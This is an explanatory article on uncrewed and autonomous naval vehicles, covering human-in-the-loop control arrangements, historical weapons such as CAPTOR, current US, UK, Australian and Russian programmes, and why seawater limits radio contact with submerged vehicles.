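# Autonomous submarines and naval drones in warfare, and the time they leave for human judgement

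## What autonomous naval vehicles are and what decision time means

Autonomous naval vehicles are uncrewed boats and submersibles that can do some or all of their work without a person steering them. Navies use them to survey the seabed, hunt mines, watch shipping, track submarines and, more recently, attack. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov (2026), the United States first used uncrewed boats in combat in July 2026, when three of them struck an Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas. The spread of these vehicles changes how long people have to judge before force is used and, in some cases, whether anyone judges the particular target at all.

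An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is a submersible with nobody aboard. An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with nobody aboard, steered remotely, by its own software, or by both. The boundaries of these categories depend partly on custom. *Unmanned Sea Vehicle*, a market definition from the defence publisher Janes, includes self-propelled craft on or under the water but excludes "one-way attack platforms such as torpedoes". A strict reading would exclude one-way attack boats, which carry explosives and are destroyed when they hit their targets, but navies and reporters still call them USVs.

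### Size classes

The US Navy sorts USVs by length and UUVs by diameter, and Janes follows the same standard. The USV figures below come from a 2019 briefing by NAVSEA, the command that buys the navy's ships, and the UUV figures come from SAE International's *Designing Rugged SWaP-Optimized MOSA Solutions for UUVs* (2021). The two scales are independent, so the USVs and UUVs in the same row are not matched by size.

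| USV class | Length | UUV class | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | up to 7 m | Small | 3–10 in (8–25 cm) |
| Small | 7–12 m | Medium | 10–21 in (25–53 cm) |
| Medium | 12–50 m | Large | 21–84 in (53–213 cm) |
| Large | over 50 m | Extra-large | over 84 in (213 cm) |

A UUV's diameter determines how it gets into the water. A standard US submarine torpedo is 21 inches wide, so UUVs up to medium size can fit a torpedo tube. All but the extra-large class need a host to carry them to their operating area, according to Marine Technology Magazine (2021), and people can put the smallest over the side by hand. An extra-large UUV is roughly the size of a subway car, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024), and can sail straight from a pier.

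These boundaries shift. In 2004 the U.S. Navy planned its UUV classes by weight, and the heaviest was about 20,000 pounds (9 tonnes); Boeing's Orca, the navy's current extra-large vehicle, weighs 85 tons. The Congressional Research Service described a medium USV programme for vessels under 200 feet (61 metres) and a large one for vessels of 200 to 300 feet, so a 55-metre boat would be large on the 2019 scale but medium on this one. Programme names are even less stable. The navy merged those two programmes into the Modular Attack Surface Craft in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). Gassler testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the navy has since cancelled that competition in favour of a new family of medium USVs.

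### Having no crew, navigating alone and choosing targets

Neither size nor the word "uncrewed" shows how much a vehicle does without people. "Uncrewed" means only that nobody is aboard, and an operator may still be steering the boat throughout its voyage. The Naval Ocean Systems Center, once the US Navy's lead laboratory for ocean engineering, used "UUV" for both remotely operated and autonomous vehicles, according to one of its reports.

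A vehicle can navigate autonomously, following a route, keeping clear of a fishing boat and coming home, without a weapon or any function for picking targets. US defence officials described autonomy to Congress's auditors as a set of behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, that depend on sensing, communications and data management working together (GAO, *Uncrewed Maritime Systems*, 2022). An autonomous vehicle can also have people on board. The Congressional Research Service expected the navy's large "unmanned" vessels to carry a few crew members at times, particularly while engineers worked out the technology.

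An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as A News explained in its coverage of UN talks on such weapons. An explosive boat is not an autonomous weapon if an operator picks the target ship and steers the boat into it. An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence or the ability to travel, and some of the oldest are naval mines moored by a chain.

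People confuse these three things partly because they look the same from outside. Video of a small boat striking a warship shows little more than that nobody was aboard. A News noted that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack, so any combat report that calls a vehicle "autonomous" without explaining how people were involved warrants caution.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

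Suppose an armed USV is patrolling at night, and its radar and camera detect a small, fast craft that could be an attacker or someone fishing.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The boat transmits the radar track and the picture to an operator ashore and holds fire until the operator approves, so it does not attack if the radio link drops.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it in time. The boat transmits the same picture with notice that it will fire in thirty seconds. If the supervisor is busy with another screen, the attack goes ahead. It also goes ahead if the link drops, unless the designers programmed the boat to hold fire when it loses contact.

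With the human out of the loop, the boat's software compares the craft with a description loaded before departure and attacks if the two match. The operator learns of the attack afterwards, if at all. Nobody has looked at this particular craft and judged it, but a commander decided before the encounter to permit attacks within limits on place, time and type of target. This permission is called advance authorisation, and the commander gives it under rules of engagement, which are a government's orders on when its military may use force.

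Asking what happens when the person does nothing is a quick way to classify a system. The labels describe an arrangement but are a poor guide to how well it works. An operator who approves every request within two seconds still counts as in the loop. A supervisor who has thirty seconds to watch twelve boats is on the loop, though for most of those boats the result may be much the same as having no supervisor. A vehicle's label can also change, since one boat could run under all three arrangements on a single patrol.

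### From detection to assessment

An attack at sea has several steps. In detection, a sensor registers that something is there. Identification establishes what it is, such as a warship or a tanker, and whether it is friendly or hostile. The next step is to decide whether to use force against it. Correct identification is not enough to settle that decision, because the law of war also requires an attacker to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take precautions. After the attack, the attacker assesses what was hit and whether to attack again. Designers can assign any of these steps to software and leave the others to people. A machine that carries out every step is very different from one that detects and identifies targets but leaves the decision to a person.

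Decision time is the time a person has to make a judgement between detection and the last moment when action can still work. For a defender, that moment comes well before impact, because guns and missiles need time to take effect. For an attacker, it comes when the target moves out of reach.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a boat ten minutes away, and the ship's guns must open fire at least two minutes before the boat arrives. That leaves eight minutes. If the crew takes five minutes to point a camera at the boat and get the picture to the captain, the captain has three minutes to decide whether to fire.

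People can lose those three minutes in different ways. A faster boat shortens the time available. Several boats arriving together don't shorten it, but they split the captain's attention, leaving thirty seconds for each of six boats. If a vehicle is out of contact, nobody can reach it between detection and attack. The commander may have had weeks to think before it sailed, but had to do that thinking without seeing the target. A slow, quiet vehicle that is out of contact can therefore leave less room for judgement about a particular ship than a fast missile does.

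### Mines, homing torpedoes and CAPTOR

Navies have laid mines for well over a century, deciding to attack before any target appears. A typical contact mine floats below the surface on a mooring cable and explodes when a hull strikes it. The collision replaces detection, identification and decision, so a ferry sets the mine off as readily as a battleship. People use their judgement in choosing where and when to lay the field, and states agreed limits on such mines as early as 1907. Mines remain in use, and *Underwater Mines*, a page by the US ocean agency NOAA, describes them as easy and inexpensive to build and harder than ever to detect and counter.

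The homing torpedo moved part of the choice of target into the weapon. Older torpedoes followed a course their crew had calculated to hit a chosen ship, while a homing torpedo steers towards whatever its sensors pick up. NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference, lists an American homing torpedo that entered service in 1949. It searched in a spiral, listening for sound and sending out its own pulses, and received its last settings through a cable that was cut as it left the tube. Its range was 15,000 yards at 27 knots, so it could run for about sixteen minutes, during which nobody could correct or recall it. The crew had normally detected something before firing, though, so a person had decided to fire at a particular contact, even if the torpedo then found another.

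CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", removed that prior contact. It was the US Navy's main anti-submarine mine in the Cold War. According to Military Periscope, aircraft or submarines laid it in barriers in deep water, and each mine consisted of an anchor and a container that held a Mark 46 torpedo, a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures, the characteristic sounds of different vessels. The VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by veterans of a US patrol squadron, explains that the mine listened with passive sonar, which emits nothing, and could tell submarines from surface ships by their sound. When it classified a nearby sound as a submarine, it released the torpedo, which homed only on submerged targets.

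CAPTOR thus carried out the whole sequence from detection to attack without a person, decades before modern machine learning. It meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, although it could not navigate. It is less clear how well it could tell one submarine from another. *MK-46 Torpedo*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, says it fired on a "hostile contact", and the veterans write of an "enemy submarine", but they describe only an ability to tell submarines from ships, which is not enough to distinguish a Soviet submarine from an American one. The signature library may have helped. Avoiding attacks on friendly submarines presumably depended largely on the people who chose where to put the barrier and kept their own submarines out of it.

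According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Navy is planning a seabed mine called Hammerhead, which would be armed with an anti-submarine torpedo and broadly similar to CAPTOR. The Navy wants to use extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicles, a new means of delivery, to lay it covertly.

### From the 1988 programme to Umm Qasr

Vehicles that could navigate alone developed separately, and most of the early ones carried no weapons. By the time NOSC reviewed its work, the US Navy had spent nearly three decades building 21 remotely operated and autonomous submersible systems. In 1988 the navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, agreed to find out whether unmanned undersea vehicles (UUVs) could carry out specific naval missions. According to *Unmanned Undersea Vehicle*, a page of DARPA's own history, engineers would build autonomous test vehicles, develop the mission equipment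 separately, and then join the two. The navy first wanted a UUV that a submarine could launch, either to guide the submarine through waters that might be mined or to search an area for mines.

Draper Labs built the prototypes, and the programme planned three sets of equipment for them: a tactical acoustic system, a mine search system and a remote surveillance system. The Naval Submarine League reported at the time that the mission software was expected to use "artificial intelligence" algorithms akin to human thought. After the Cold War the navy changed the goal to a tethered vehicle for scouting mines in shallow water. The tether made the vehicle less independent but kept it physically linked to the people in charge. DARPA credits the work with many follow-on projects, but GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that the navy had researched such systems for several decades with limited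 success in turning them into programmes that buy equipment for the fleet.

UUVs first proved useful in war for hunting mines. In March 2003, supply and hospital ships needed to reach the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr through channels that Iraqi forces had mined. The US Navy sent REMUS, a torpedo-shaped survey vehicle that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution had designed for coastal science. It was just over five feet long, weighed 82 pounds (37 kilograms) and could run for up to 22 hours at three to five knots, according to a fact sheet by the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for some of its development. Operators programmed each mission on a laptop. Once in the water, REMUS followed its route, switched between methods of navigation without instruction and returned with its sonar images.

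According to the Office of Naval Research's *Men, Mammals, and Machines* (2003), once the images had been processed, trained dolphins inspected the suspicious objects because they were better at telling a mine from a rock. Navy and marine teams then destroyed the mines. The operation let in nearly 250 tons of food and other supplies. These accounts come from the sponsor, and they say only that "several" mines were destroyed and don't say how many, if any, REMUS missed. However, slides published in 2005 by NDIA, a defence industry association, quote a navy officer calling UUVs the "main workhorses" of the clearance.

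REMUS navigated by itself but did not carry out attacks. It handled detection, dolphins did much of the identification, and people decided whether to attack and controlled the explosives. People also had time to check again before deciding, because a mine on the seabed stays in place.

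## The main vehicles and their military roles

REMUS collected sonar images at Umm Qasr, and people made every decision about explosives. Many of the uncrewed vehicles that navies now buy still divide the work this way, but how much the software must decide alone depends on the vehicle's role. A boat watching a strait has to avoid collisions and report what it detects, while a submersible laying mines has to confirm that it has reached the right place to lay them, without being able to check with an operator.

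### Surveillance

Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) can take over some of the long, mostly uneventful work of watching the sea, which is expensive to do with crewed ships and aircraft. The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in 2021 to bring uncrewed systems and artificial intelligence into its 5th Fleet, which covers about 2.5 million square miles in and around the Middle East. ExecutiveGov reported that the task force has tested, upgraded or operated more than 23 different systems, and that another US fleet uses USVs to map trafficking routes in the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico.

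In the best-described endurance test, the American manufacturer Saronic ran eight of its 24-foot (7.3-metre) Corsair boats day and night for a week in January 2026, more than 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres) offshore. According to the company's account, published by MarineLink as *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026), one boat held its position for five days and started its engine only when it needed to. Staff controlled the missions from a centre ashore and from support craft at sea. Saronic also claims that Corsair can loiter for more than 50 days, over ten times the five days it reported.

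On a patrol like this, the software steers, avoids other vessels and manages power. It may also choose which contacts to report, and an operator can't judge a boat that the software leaves off the screen.

### Hunting submarines

To find a submarine, a navy usually has to listen over a wide area for a long time, and navies have used frigates, aircraft and other submarines for this. The US Navy's Sea Hunter and Seahawk, two uncrewed prototypes about 135 feet (41 metres) long, carry sensors that extend the reach of crewed ships and send them data. The crewed fleet still carries out any attack.

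The navy gave Leidos a contract in 2017 to build Seahawk as an improvement on Sea Hunter, and Leidos kept the three-hulled shape but reworked the machinery to need as little human attention as possible, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. Leidos delivered Seahawk in 2021, four years after winning the contract. The vessel was unarmed and carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. A Leidos executive said then that its systems could run for months without maintenance or a crew.

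On 14 October 2026 Hung Cao, the acting navy secretary, announced that a large USV had sailed with the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts, the first to deploy with a US carrier group. The details are less firm than the announcement. A Bloomberg report, which ran as The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), has the group leaving San Diego for the Middle East in late September, while The Maritime Executive gives 8 October. Both name the vessel as Seahawk, Bloomberg on the word of one unnamed person. The navy had released pictures in September of a destroyer practising refuelling with Seahawk, which makes the identification likely. Even so, the navy had still disclosed neither the vessel nor its payload by mid-November, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*

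A vessel's military role depends more on its payload than on its name. With a sonar aboard, Seahawk is a scout whose reports people can check. Cao told his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", and arming a vessel raises the question of who gives permission to fire. His remark may describe the navy's ambition rather than this voyage.

The navy has since ordered vessels that are not tied to submarine hunting, because their role depends on what it loads into their shipping containers. In September 2026 it chose three companies, HII, Galliano Marine Services and Saronic, to build ten medium USVs each, at an average of about $40 million per vessel. The vessels must have a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderately rough seas, with up to 25 tonnes of payload in at least two 40-foot containers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels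 for $1.2B*. HII proposes its version, Romulus, for surveillance, mine clearance, strike, defence against drones and launching other uncrewed craft, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Takes First Big Unmanned Step, Buying 30 Production MUSV Hulls*.

To qualify, each boat had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles after a single input from a control station. The navy tested whether the boats could perceive their surroundings and follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. A vessel could pass these tests of seamanship without being able to tell a missile boat from a trawler.

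Under a plan called Atlantic Bastion, Britain's Royal Navy intends to use a network of sensors and crewed and uncrewed craft to track Russian submarines and protect cables and pipelines. The first phase, a £90 million investment in sensors, uncrewed vehicles and AI, would give warships and attack submarines earlier warning, according to the Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables*. Molinelli (2025), in *UK*, expected the first sensor to be the SG-1 Fathom, an underwater glider from the defence company Helsing that listens for submarines.

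Earlier warning gives commanders more time to decide. If a glider detects a submarine an hour before a frigate would have, the frigate's captain has another hour to identify it. This depends on the glider sending its message promptly and its software classifying the sound correctly. The navy's stated aim for the network, which Molinelli quotes, is to find and track opponents and "if required act against" them, but it does not specify which craft would act.

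### Laying mines

Boeing's Orca is the clearest example of an uncrewed vehicle with a minelaying role. It is 85 feet (26 metres) long, with diesel-electric propulsion and a 34-foot (10-metre) payload bay. ExecutiveGov lists covert minelaying among its tasks, along with surveillance, seabed work and, eventually, support for strikes. A crewed submarine can also lay mines, but doing so close to a hostile port puts its crew at risk.

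Orca would leave a pier, travel to the chosen area, work out its position, release its load and return, without needing to identify any ship, which the mine does later. If the load were Hammerhead, the torpedo-carrying mine that the navy plans to lay with vehicles of this size, a single advance authorisation would cover both Orca's placement of the mine and the mine's choice of target. A navigation error by Orca could then put the mine outside the area that the commander approved, and the commander might not find out.

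The navy accepted its first Orca test vehicle in December 2023. ExecutiveGov, citing Defense News, reports that a May 2026 shipbuilding plan moved Orca from experiment to planned purchase, with money for two vehicles in fiscal 2027 and 16 (presumably including those two) through fiscal 2031. This is a single trade-press account and gives no price per vehicle. Both the purchase plan and the specifications above should count as unconfirmed. The account also lists a parallel purchase of 47 medium USVs but doesn't make clear how the 30 that the navy ordered in September relate to that total.

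### Clearing mines

Clearing mines used to mean sending a crew or a diver into the minefield. With the US Navy's current equipment, which reached initial service in 2023, a ship sends out a USV built by Textron Systems that tows a sonar. A helicopter also takes part. Knifefish, a medium UUV from General Dynamics, finds mines that are buried or surrounded by clutter. The Mk 19 hovers along ships' hulls and harbour floors to look for limpet mines, explosives that divers attach by hand, so navy divers have to do less of that search themselves. The REMUS 300, a descendant of the vehicle used at Umm Qasr, is light enough for two people to carry.

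ExecutiveGov calls mine clearance the US Navy's most proven use of uncrewed vehicles. HII has delivered more than 90 Mk 18 Mod 2 vehicles since 2012, and US forces sent underwater drones to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. This use must be well proven partly because people have time to check the results, as they did at Umm Qasr. The dangerous mistake is a missed mine, because nobody has a reason to check a spot the software didn't flag.

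### Work on the seabed

Navies want to inspect undersea cables and pipelines, place sensors beside them and, in wartime, perhaps cut those of an enemy. Divers and specially equipped submarines have done most of this work. An attack submarine can now stay at a distance and send an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) instead.

In 2025 USS Delaware, an American attack submarine in European waters, launched and recovered a UUV called Yellow Moray through a torpedo tube. *USS Delaware Completes First Yellow Moray UUV Operations* (Cole, 2025) describes this as the first time a forward-deployed submarine had done so to complete a tactical objective. Yellow Moray, a version of the REMUS 600, made three trips of six to ten hours without help from divers, according to Ocean News' *US Navy Highlights Breakthrough UUV Operations Using HII-Built Technologies*. People had programmed its mission beforehand,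 so its software mainly had to navigate, including back into the tube.

According to Naval Today's *US Navy’s Virginia-class sub conducts underwater drone mission*, a component failed during the deployment, and the submarine force had to replace it and return the UUV to the region before the successful launches. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has since given HII a contract for a launch and recovery system. Baird Maritime's *US DoD unit selects technology for submarine-launched drones* reports that a newer HII vehicle navigated into a tube during a test in a New York State lake in July 2025.

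Larger vehicles can carry more equipment and don't need a submarine to launch them. In April 2025 the Pentagon asked industry for an extra-large UUV that could navigate without GPS, dive below 200 metres and drop "various payloads to the sea floor", which could include sensors or mines. It picked Anduril's Dive-XL in March 2026. *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* (Fletcher, 2026) describes an all-electric vehicle that can stay submerged throughout its voyage and carry up to three payload modules, some of which could hold smaller UUVs for surveillance or attack. Anduril claims a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 kilometres). The Pentagon's minimum is half that, according to ExecutiveGov.

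Ghost Shark is the Australian vehicle built on the same technology. The Royal Australian Navy adopted it in September 2025, and Fletcher gives three years for delivery of the fleet. Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy's Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* puts Australia's investment at A$1.7 billion. That sum may cover development, a factory and support as well as the hulls, so dividing it by the number of vehicles would not give a fair price for each. Anduril's maritime lead in Britain told Shephard that the Australian navy had chosen the payloads to suit its own needs, and that the company would adapt Dive-XL for other customers rather than export Ghost Shark unchanged.

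Britain is one possible customer. The UK government's *At least six new air defence warships to defend UK waters* lists four uncrewed types to work with its crewed ships, which are Type 91 to carry missiles, Type 92 to sense underwater, Type 93 as an extra-large UUV and Type 94 to carry other sensors. Molinelli calls Type 93 Chariot, places it within Atlantic Bastion, and expects the Royal Navy to learn from Excalibur, an experimental submersible it already has. In late November 2026 Britain was still working out its requirements, so the design of Type 93 was not settled.

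### Strike

Ukraine made uncrewed strikes at sea practical with small, remotely controlled boats full of explosives. Sutton (2025), in *Overview Of Ukrainian Maritime Drones (USVs) Of The Russo-Ukrainian War*, credits two-way satellite communication, chiefly through Starlink, which lets an operator see the view from the boat and change the plan as the target moves. Because the boat carries no crew, it can be small, and the navy can risk losing it on missions that would be unacceptable with people aboard. Sutton expects automation to reduce the need for the operator but thinks this is some way off.

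Corsair is a similar boat. It carries about 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms), and The Maritime Executive's *Saronic Secures $392M Unmanned-Vessel Contract From the U.S. Navy* (2025) compares it with Ukraine's Magura boats in payload, speed and range. The three boats that struck Bandar Abbas in July 2026 were Corsairs. The contract is worth $392 million, but the price per boat can't be calculated without the number of boats.

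ExecutiveGov reports that Saronic's Corsair has a range of 1,000 nautical miles and can reach speeds above 35 knots. At 35 knots it would cover that distance in about 29 hours, but Saronic's long runs lasted more than 92 hours, so the range figure probably applies to a much slower speed. A Corsair could approach slowly for days, then sprint and leave a defender only minutes to respond.

Saronic says its boats also navigated with communications disabled. If so, a boat that loses its radio link can continue its voyage. Whether it continues an attack depends on what the navy allows its software to do without that link.

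Some newer projects combine steps that older vehicles kept separate. In August 2026 the arms maker Raytheon and its partner Composite Energy Technologies announced that they had carried out an underwater launch from HADALUS, a low-cost, long-endurance UUV, during a navy exercise. ExecutiveGov sees the launch as a step towards one vehicle that can detect a target, find it again and attack it on a single mission. Britain's Type 91 missile vessel, by contrast, could supply only the launcher and leave detection and decision to the crewed warship that controls it.

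### Russia's boats and submersibles

Much of the public detail about Russian USVs comes from Ukraine. Its military intelligence published a catalogue of more than 20 types on 25 August 2026, and only a small minority appear to be intended for one-way attack, according to Shephard's *Russia's uncrewed boat portfolio hints at future naval demand* (2026). Most are for reconnaissance, seabed survey, mine clearance, supply or relaying radio signals.

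*В ГУР рассказали о характеристиках российских морских дронов*, an article by the Ukrainian news outlet 24tv.ua, lists Russian naval drones and their capabilities. The Murena-300S can lay mines, clear them, launch small aerial drones or ram a target. An operator can control another boat, the Katran, from 1,000 kilometres away. The list also includes a home-made wooden attack boat with a warhead of up to 200 kilograms. The only entry involving China is a joint project with Russia and Belarus, a multipurpose craft for rescue, fisheries protection and environmental monitoring that can send live video.

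According to Ukraine, the heaviest boat, the BEK-1000, can carry a tonne of cargo, reach 40 knots and travel more than 500 kilometres. TechRadar's *Ukraine flags that Russia could have a secret fleet* repeats such figures but warns that independent verification is limited and that some may describe hopes rather than working boats. It also suggests that some boats cover these distances "without human monitoring", which is hard to reconcile with the remote control listed in the catalogue and with StrategyPage's *Russia* (2026), which describes operator-controlled drones in Russian attacks at sea. Ukrainian intelligence told reporters that the threat was growing but that Russia's work remained largely experimental, according to EMPR.media's *Russia Prepares Maritime Drones Against Ukraine*.

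Less is public about the underwater vehicles. StrategyPage names two, Klavesin-2R-PM and Vityaz-D. *Насколько опасны российские морские беспилотники?*, a translated magazine article by Сучу, lists tasks such as search, tracking underwater objects and seabed mapping, and also mentions the nuclear-armed Poseidon. It relays a claim by Nikolai Patrushev, an aide to Russia's president, that Russia is in many respects ahead of other countries in developing such vehicles. He offered no evidence that outsiders could check.

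### Size, range, payload and cost

In the table, "maker" marks a manufacturer's claim, "Ukraine" marks a Ukrainian claim about a Russian boat, and "required" marks a figure the navy asked for. The Orca figures come only from ExecutiveGov.

| Vehicle | Size | Range or endurance | Payload | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (US) | 85 ft (26 m), 85 tons | — | 34-ft (10 m) bay | — | In testing; plan for 2 in fiscal 2027, 16 through 2031 (unconfirmed) |
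| Dive-XL (US) | Fits freight containers (maker) | Over 2,000 nautical miles (maker) | Up to three modules (maker) | — | Pentagon chose it in March 2026 for an extended demonstration |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | Extra-large | — | Specific to Australia | A$1.7 billion for the programme | Australia adopted it in September 2025 |
| Type 93 (UK) | Extra-large | — | — | — | Requirements in development |
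| Yellow Moray (US) | Fits a 21-in (53 cm) torpedo tube | Trips of 6–10 hours | — | — | USS Delaware used it in 2025 |
| Seahawk (US) | 42 m, 145 tons | Months (maker) | Sonar and surveillance equipment in 2021 | — | Probably the USV with the carrier group in October 2026 |
| New medium USVs (US) | — | 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots (required) | Up to 25 tonnes (required) | About $40 million each | Navy ordered 30; first deliveries due in fiscal 2027 |
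| Corsair (US) | 24 ft (7.3 m) | 1,000 nautical miles (maker) | 1,000 lb (450 kg) | $392 million contract, number of boats unknown | In production and in use |
| BEK-1000 (Russia) | — | Over 500 km (Ukraine) | 1 tonne (Ukraine) | — | Unclear |

### Numbers against distance, upkeep and delay

The argument for buying many cheap vehicles is mostly about which losses a navy can bear. General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Royal Navy, argued in *First Sea Lord Speech at RUSI* that no navy will have unlimited money, so Britain must stop assuming it needs ever larger and more expensive ships and bring down the cost of each unit. He said uncrewed craft would add to the crewed fleet, not replace it. An Anduril executive made a similar point about submarines, telling reporters that a very small number of extremely capable vessels patrol the deep sea and that robots could supplement them. Anduril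 sells such robots, but a navy with only a few submarines can't put one everywhere.

Ukraine's success, the usual evidence for naval drones, came in an enclosed sea near the coast they were launched from. Shephard reported that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's senior officer, told a conference in Venice in October 2026 to try the same thing across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. Corsair's claimed range is a fifth of that distance, and a new medium USV that exactly met its requirement would run out of fuel halfway, after 100 hours. The navy has dropped the high-speed and refuelling-at-sea requirements for its next round of medium USVs. This may make the boats cheaper and, at lower speeds, extend their range, but it leaves open how they would keep going once the fuel runs out. Dive-XL can travel to a port by truck or train, but something still has to carry it across the ocean if the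 mission is beyond its range.

Upkeep is harder to assess because so few vehicles have spent long at sea alone. The 26-hour qualifying run covered 360 nautical miles at an average of about 14 knots. A Pacific crossing at 25 knots takes more than eight days, so the run did not test whether parts such as pumps would last that long. A failed component on Yellow Moray delayed a mission, but the submarine force could replace the part and send the vehicle back to the region. An Orca that broke down off a hostile coast would have no such help. Jenkins noted that Ukraine has to upgrade its drones daily because Russia keeps finding ways to jam them. A boat that spends months at sea would be hard to upgrade that often.

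Small boats have faced much shorter delays than large vehicles. Corsair went from prototype to production in under a year, and the US Navy's small-USV fleet grew from four to hundreds during 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. Seahawk took nine years to go from contract to joining a carrier group. Its builder, Leidos, then received $15 million for its entry in the medium USV competition but no production order. Two other companies, Blue Water Autonomy and Saildrone, have sued the navy over how it made the earlier prototype awards.

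The case for using large numbers of cheap boats is therefore strong near a friendly coast but still unproven in the open ocean, where they need support from tankers, transport ships or a carrier group. That dependence creates a problem of command as well as supply. If the ship controlling a group of USVs sinks, a scenario Shephard raises, the boats will follow whatever instructions someone wrote for that case before they sailed.

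## Why underwater vehicles must act without contact

A submerged UUV is normally out of contact, because seawater absorbs nearly all radio. A boat on the surface usually loses contact only when something has gone wrong, such as an enemy jamming the radio or sinking the ship that controls the boat. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a submerged UUV must therefore plan and steer without relying on an operator in real time. The survey is about navigation. Whether a UUV must also decide by itself to attack is a separate question, which depends on more than physics.

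### How seawater stops radio

Salt water contains charged particles, mostly sodium and chloride ions, that are free to move. When a radio wave enters the water, its electric field pushes these ions back and forth, which turns the wave's energy into heat. A signal that can cross an ocean through air, which has very few free charges, therefore fades within metres underwater.

Engineers measure the loss by the skin depth, which *Introduction to Electromagnetic Theory and the Physics of Conducting Solids* (2017) defines as the distance over which a wave's amplitude falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value. For a good conductor such as seawater, the skin depth δ is

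δ = √(2 / (ωμσ))

Here ω is the angular frequency, which is 2π times the number of cycles per second. The magnetic permeability, μ, is almost the same in seawater as in empty space, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre. The conductivity, σ, varies with salt and temperature. The website Space Academy uses 4 siemens per metre, while *Investigation on Radio Wave Propagation in Shallow Seawater* (Jimenez, Quintana and colleagues, 2016) gives a typical value of about 5.

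A 10 kHz signal, far below the frequencies of broadcast radio, has an angular frequency of about 62,800 radians per second. With a conductivity of 4, ωμσ is about 0.316, so √(2/ωμσ) is about 2.5 metres. The amplitude falls to 37% of its previous value with every 2.5 metres of depth. At 20 metres only about 0.035% of the amplitude remains, which is roughly a ten-millionth of the power. Sensitive receivers can still detect that, but Space Academy says 20 metres is probably their limit.

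Higher frequencies penetrate water much less, because skin depth is inversely proportional to the square root of the frequency. At 50 MHz it is about 3.8 centimetres, according to *Surface Wave-Based Underwater Radio Communication* (2018). Video needs the wide bandwidth that only high frequencies offer, but the signals that reach a submerged vehicle are low-frequency and carry the least data. A 10 kHz link can carry perhaps a few hundred bits per second.

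Such a link also runs only one way, because a submarine can receive the signal on a long trailing wire but has no room for the transmitter. A 10 kHz wave is 30 kilometres long in air, and the shore stations that transmit near this frequency need antennas covering square kilometres. Signals at 70 to 90 Hz reach deeper, with a skin depth of nearly 30 metres, but carry only a few characters a minute. Space Academy calls them "bell-ringers" because they are mainly used to tell a submarine to come up for a longer message.

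Researchers have found ways round this over short distances. A radio wave can travel along the boundary between water and air, or between water and seabed, and lose less energy than it would in the water. *Transmission of high-definition video signals underwater using surface electromagnetic waves* (2022) describes a system that sent live video this way, but only about 8 metres, in a pool much less salty than the sea. Jimenez and colleagues put loop antennas on the floor of a harbour in the Canary Islands and measured signals between them at 2 to 6 metres. They also note that a signal between two divers a kilometre apart and 2 metres down would weaken less than expected, because the wave can rise into the air, cross above the water and come back down. That could help a vehicle just under the surface, but it would do little for one at 200 metres.

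Light works better than radio over short distances underwater. Xu, Irigoien and Alouini (2024), in *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean*, report that blue-green light can carry 10 megabits per second over about 100 metres, but murky water scatters it. A vehicle could use light to send its data to a nearby ship or seabed station, but not to a headquarters ashore.

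### Sending sound instead

Sound is a pressure wave, so seawater's conductivity does not block it the way it blocks radio waves. An acoustic modem turns a digital message into sound and back. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026) puts the range of such links at tens of kilometres, their data rate at 1 to 10 kilobits per second and their signal speed at 1.5 kilometres per second. At that speed a message takes 20 seconds to cover 30 kilometres, and the reply takes another 20.

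The low data rate is a bigger obstacle than the delay. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so sending it at 10 kilobits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Real data rates vary widely. *Above and Below* (2026) cites commercial modems that reach 62.5 kilobits per second, while *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) describes small research vehicles that exchange 30 bytes every four seconds, enough for a position, a depth and a status code. The times in the third column below come from simple division and ignore lost or repeated messages.

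| Link | Data rate | Time for a 1 MB image | Source for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, small research fleet | 60 bit/s | 37 hours | *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* |
| Sound, 100 km or more | Up to 1 kbit/s | At least 2 hours 13 minutes | Xu and colleagues |
| Sound, 5–100 km | About 10 kbit/s | 13 minutes | Xu and colleagues |
| Sound, fast commercial modem | 62.5 kbit/s | 2 minutes | *Above and Below* |
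| Blue-green light, about 100 m | 10 Mbit/s | Under 1 second | Xu and colleagues |

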